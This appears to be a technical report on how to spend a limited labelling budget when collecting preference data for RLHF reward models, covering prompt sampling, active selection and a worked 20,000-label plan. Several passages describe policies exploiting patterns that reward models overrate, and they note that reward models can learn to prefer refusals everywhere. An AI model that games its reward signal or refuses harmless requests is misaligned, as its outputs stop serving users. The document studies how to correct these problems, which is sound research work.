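The case for general data is strongest where different groups agree on what makes an answer better. Preferences learned from forum votes about mathematics carry over to chatbot answers because forum voters and chatbot users both dislike errors and irrelevance. More general data also made WorldPM better at detecting polished but faulty answers, which a model would otherwise learn to produce during reinforcement learning. Meta's decision to keep public comparisons alongside its own for Llama 2 is also consistent with general data being useful.

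But many of these gains are in maths and code, where rule-based checks now handle much of the scoring. Reward models are still needed largely for subjective tasks, where Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to help more than further pretraining. Their flat results on subjective tests support this, as does POLAR's large gain in creative writing from ranked examples. The main evidence against it is Skywork-Reward-V2's improvement on Arena votes, but its data may already have been a good match for Arena.

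The effect of prompts is also hard to isolate in these experiments. WorldPM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and POLAR differ from the models they are compared with in dataset size, labels, answers and often the base model, all at once. The comparison between Stack Exchange boards comes closest to changing only the prompts, but the voters and answers also changed with the topic, and the tests were general benchmarks. A better test for, say, legal work would train one reward model on 15 million general comparisons and another on the same number plus 7,000 from lawyers, then have other lawyers judge the results. The exchange rate from Arena Hard is a poor guide to the outcome, because the lawyers' labels would reflect standards that forum voters may never have applied.

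## With a fixed labelling budget, which prompts should be labelled?

For most chat products, a labelling budget is best spent on one comparison for each of many different prompts, in a mix that matches real use. Choosing prompts the reward model is unsure about can also help, but the evidence is mixed, so this is safer as a supplement to random sampling than as a replacement.

### Many prompts or many answers?

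A team with N labels can collect one comparison on each of N prompts, or K comparisons on each of N/K prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a similar choice on 11,000 maths questions. In one series of reward models, they used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from 1,375 to 11,000. Both series therefore ranged from 55,000 to 440,000 examples.

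With datasets of equal size, reward models trained on more questions consistently beat those trained on more solutions per question. The models were tested with best-of-N selection on 500 competition problems, and the advantage was larger with 64 candidates than with 4.

Maths is an unusual case, because a solution is either right or wrong. Two answers to a request for a wedding speech can differ in length, warmth and humour, so a third or fourth answer may teach a reward model more than another solution to the same equation. But a general fact about sampling points the same way for chat. Any average over n prompts with K comparisons each varies by chance, partly because of which prompts are in the sample and partly because of which answers are:

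variance = P/n + A/(nK)

If the budget is fixed at N comparisons, it is best to label one comparison on each of N different prompts. With n prompts and K comparisons on each, the variance of the estimate is P/n + A/(nK), where P is the variance between prompts and A is the variance between comparisons on the same prompt. Since nK = N, the second term is always A/N, while the first is K·P/N, which is smallest when K = 1.

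Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, reach this conclusion for the answers that a policy samples during reinforcement learning. They also work out what happens when a new prompt has a cost of its own. If each prompt costs a and each further answer b, the best number is about

K = √( (a/b) · (A/P) )

or 1 if that is larger. Tang and colleagues give no explicit rule for preference labels, but the trade-off is similar enough for a rough guide. Suppose A and P are equal. A doctor who needs eight minutes to read a patient's history and two minutes to compare a pair of answers should then do about two comparisons per history (√4 = 2). A labeller who reads a chat prompt in ten seconds and spends a minute on the answers should do one and move on.

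Labelling a prompt is least useful when its answers are all alike. Sun and colleagues showed this by having a gold reward model compare answers to different prompts. Reward models trained on these comparisons were better than those trained on the usual same-prompt comparisons, and the advantage was greatest when the answers to each prompt lacked variety. A gold model can easily compare answers to different prompts because it scores every answer on the same scale. People may find it much harder to judge whether a sonnet is better than laundry advice, so sampling more varied answers to each prompt is probably more practical.

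Another way to concentrate a budget is to have several people label the same comparison. If each label is right 75% of the time, three labels on one comparison carry about 0.45 bits of information, compared with 0.57 bits for single labels on three comparisons. Repeated labels therefore give about a fifth less information for training, but they are the only way to measure how much people disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that serves both purposes. Its annotators wrote some of the prompts, which gave better coverage of real use, and judged a preset list of shared prompts, which showed how preferences differ on the same prompt.

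### The case against picking prompts at random

In active learning, the model being trained helps decide which examples people label next. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts uniformly at random can waste a labelling budget.

Their example has a reward model with just two features. Call them directness and caution. On nearly every prompt the two answers differ only in directness, and the more direct one is better. On a single rare prompt, perhaps about mixing two medicines, the better answer is less direct and more cautious:

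| | Directness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (times a constant α) | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Better answer minus worse, common prompts | 1 | 0 |
| Better answer minus worse, rare prompt | −0.50 | 0.87 |

With the true weights, the better answer leads by α/2 on every prompt. But if the random sample misses the rare prompt, none of the labels involve caution, and training puts all the weight on directness. The reward model then scores the rare prompt's worse answer α/2 above the better one. With 100,000 prompts and 5,000 random labels, this happens at least 90% of the time.

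The proof measures a policy by its worst prompt. One backwards ranking barely changes the average over all 100,000 prompts, so random sampling does perfectly well by that standard. The proof supports deliberately labelling rare prompts that need something the common ones don't teach. A team that already knows what those prompts are can reserve labels for them.

Das and colleagues' algorithm selects prompts automatically. It tracks how much the reward model has learned from the labels so far about each combination of features, and selects prompts where the difference between two answers is least explored. In a test on film reviews, a reward model trained this way on 5% of the labels was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. In a second test, on Anthropic's comparisons, the resulting policy beat the one from random sampling about 60% of the time. However, the researchers had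 deliberately raised the share of close calls in the training pool to 56%, from about 43% in the source data, to show the value of careful selection. The advantage could therefore be smaller on ordinary data.

### Wide uncertainty or a close call?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty alone is the wrong thing to look for. Suppose the reward model estimates that one answer leads by 3 points, give or take 2. That is a wide range, but all of it is above zero, so the winner is already clear. Another pair has an estimated lead of 0.2, give or take 0.5, and there the winner is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

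(width of the uncertainty) − |estimated lead|

which is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second. A rule based on width alone would label the first.

The saving can be large in a simplified case with d kinds of comparison, each depending on its own feature. The better answer leads by 1 in every kind but one, where it leads by only ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width-based rule needs about d/ε² labels to get every kind right, because it labels all kinds almost equally until the hardest is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε², because it stops labelling a kind once the winner is clear. With 100 kinds and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

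They also tested the rule on Anthropic's comparisons, using a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with a trainable scoring layer. They added 50 labels at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. The rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than random sampling and four other selection methods. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers to new prompts, two stronger reward models also tended to give higher scores to the answers picked by the models trained with the rule, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

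This is good evidence that selection can save labels for a small reward model with fixed features. It's less clear that this leads to a better policy. In the simplified case, half the 200 labels go to one kind of comparison in which the answers are nearly equal, and a policy loses little by choosing the slightly worse one. In the theory, every wrong ranking is a failure, however small the difference between the answers. Zhao and Jun leave open how a better reward model affects the final policy.

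Choosing only the closest calls can also give poor results. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun made 40 of them hard and gave all the hard ones the same underlying direction. A rule that always labelled the pair with the smallest estimated lead concentrated on those 40, so its labels gave little information about the rest, and it did significantly worse than random sampling.

### When random sampling is hard to beat

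*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and took fresh answers from the policy throughout training. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts about helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. Active selection did not win noticeably more often than random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long.

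Oh and colleagues' method chose prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest estimated lead. This is nearly the opposite of Zhao and Jun's preference for pairs that are close, so the result doesn't refute their rule. Oh and colleagues also used models as labellers, so the extra time matters less to a team that pays people for every label. But their explanation for the failure could apply to other selection methods. When the policy writes the answers itself, a random pair is already relevant to what the policy needs to learn, which leaves less room for a selection rule to help.

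Active selection did help in one case, when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on harmlessness prompts. With random sampling, some training runs collapsed, which lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another. With active selection, the score barely changed.

Other experiments suggest that useful comparisons are close but not tied:

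- He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had a language model score several answers to each prompt from 0 to 9. Prompts whose answers got similar scores made better DPO training data than prompts whose answers varied widely, with gains of 3.7 and 4.6 points on two chat benchmarks. Within a prompt, pairs two or three points apart worked best.
- Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, threw out pairs with equal scores, because there was nothing to learn from them, and pairs with extreme differences, because a reward model can already rank those. They didn't test this filter separately.
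- *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) favours pairs with small predicted differences and recommends spending more of the budget in early rounds. Its labeller was simulated, and every label cost the same. People probably take longer over close calls, so a real budget would buy fewer of them.

Noise limits all these methods, since a comparison may be close because people disagree about it. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different active methods will perform similarly on very noisy data. It also finds that the model used to select the data substantially affects the result. Data selected to suit the current model may therefore suit a later one less well, whereas a random sample of users' prompts doesn't depend on any model.

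### Fix the shares, then select

Selecting by uncertainty changes the prompt distribution. Suppose 70% of a product's prompts are general chat and 30% are code, and the reward model is unsure about 10% of the chat prompts and 40% of the coding prompts. If the team labels only uncertain prompts, 63% of its dataset will be code.

Tang and colleagues' theory gives a way to judge how much this matters. Their limit on a reward model's error in use contains a factor for mismatched prompts,

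C = √( Σ p_use(x)² / p_train(x) )

which is 1 when the two distributions are the same. Applied to the two kinds of prompt in the example, C is about 1.21, so the guarantee is 21% looser. That is a tolerable price if the selected prompts are much more informative. But if selection had left code with 1% of the labels, C would be about 3.1. Giving a kind of prompt too many labels does limited harm, while nearly leaving one out does a lot.

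A simple remedy is to fix the number of labels for each category first, then use uncertainty only to choose prompts within each category. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) takes the first step on a small scale. Its 4,000 prompts include exactly 1,200 from FLAN, 700 from ShareGPT and 500 questions with false premises, with the rest from two other sources. These quotas are based on where the prompts came from, whereas a product team would want quotas based on what its users ask. Hu and colleagues likewise sampled prompts from diverse categories before considering difficulty, then dropped only the prompts on which their own model came close to GPT-4, about 10% of the total. Skywork's retrieval of comparisons similar to those its reward model got wrong would also be safer within fixed quotas.

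Even with quotas, an uncertainty rule may pick strange or garbled requests for the coding share over the everyday ones that most users send. Choosing part of each share at random keeps everyday requests in the data.

### Prompts that need no labels

Reinforcement learning needs no human labels, but adding more prompts does not necessarily improve the policy. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original 1 million, and the policy got no better. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

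The reward model scored each of the policy's answers against a reference, with 0.5 meaning equally good. For reasoning tasks the reference was a known solution, and for other tasks it was the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward model preferred the policy's answer to the reference. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and scored well because they contained patterns that the reward model overrated. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

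So the team added only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts to the original million, after adjusting scores within each domain because some domains score higher than others. In the larger of two models, with about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall result on a difficult internal test from 34.0 to 35.1. When the model also trained on maths and code first, the result rose to 35.4. Human judges also preferred the model trained with both changes (67.6 against 64.4). Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

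Choosing prompts for reward model training in the same way would be a mistake. A low score means that the policy's answer falls short of the reference, so the policy has room to improve, but it doesn't mean that the reward model is uncertain about which answer is better. The discarded prompts also include many on which the reward model was badly wrong. Avoiding them makes sense while the reward model is fixed, because the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. When the team next trains the reward model, though, those prompts are some of the most useful to label, because marking the overrated answer as the worse one corrects the error that the policy was exploiting.

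Hou and colleagues also recommend gathering as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but a moderate number of high-quality ones for the policy. In their own runs, which used more than 200,000 policy prompts, most of the improvement came early.

### An example with 20,000 labels

Suppose a team is building a general chat assistant that already has some users, and can afford 20,000 labels. At the speed and price that Liu and colleagues report for Skywork's annotation, collecting these labels would take seven to ten weeks and cost $2,000 to $14,000, though a commercial vendor would probably charge far more.

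The shares below are invented for illustration. A real team would estimate them by classifying a random sample of its own recent prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Training labels, random | Training labels, selected | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 35% | 3,500 | 1,750 | 400 |
| Writing | 25% | 2,500 | 1,250 | 400 |
| Practical advice | 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Coding | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
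| Other | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Rare safety cases | About 0.1% | – | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,400 |

The remaining 600 labels are repeats on test prompts.

Before choosing any prompts, the team randomly assigns a small group of users to the test set and keeps all their prompts out of training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It splits safety prompts written by labellers according to who wrote them. It also removes near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

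Each training label goes to a different prompt and compares two answers from the current policy, so the 17,000 labels cover 17,000 prompts. The 10,000 labels for random prompts come first, because a selection rule needs a trained reward model. This also puts most of the budget in the early rounds. The 5,000 selected labels then go to pairs of new answers from the updated policy that the first reward model scores almost equally, within the same shares. If a pilot shows no benefit from selection, these 5,000 labels can also go to random prompts.

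A random sample of 17,000 prompts would contain only about 17 rare safety cases, far too few to learn from. Reserving 2,000 labels for these cases gives them 12% of the training data. By Tang and colleagues' factor, this loosens the guarantee for the whole product by only about 6%. Perhaps half of the 2,000 should be harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a reward model trained only on dangerous ones may learn to prefer refusals everywhere.

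**Test prompts.** The test set has 400 prompts of each kind, whatever their share of use. If the reward model is right about 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on code is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. Splitting the 2,000 ordinary test prompts in proportion to use would leave only 200 for code and raise that uncertainty to 6.4 points. For overall accuracy, the team weights the five ordinary kinds by their share of use. It reports safety separately so that a failure there would show even if the average were high.

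Two more people label each of 300 test prompts, 50 from each row of the table. If the labellers often disagree about writing but rarely about code, the team shouldn't expect the reward model to be equally accurate on both.

A product that uses best-of-N needs a slightly different test, because picking the best of many answers is harder than ranking two. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared test sets that used the same number of simulated comparisons but had different numbers of answers per prompt. With more answers per prompt, test accuracy better predicted the quality of the answers best-of-N would return, although the benefit soon faded when the budget was small. More answers gave no significant advantage for reinforcement learning with PPO. A team that plans to use best-of-N could therefore have labellers rank four or five answers to some of the test prompts, and two answers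 to all other prompts.
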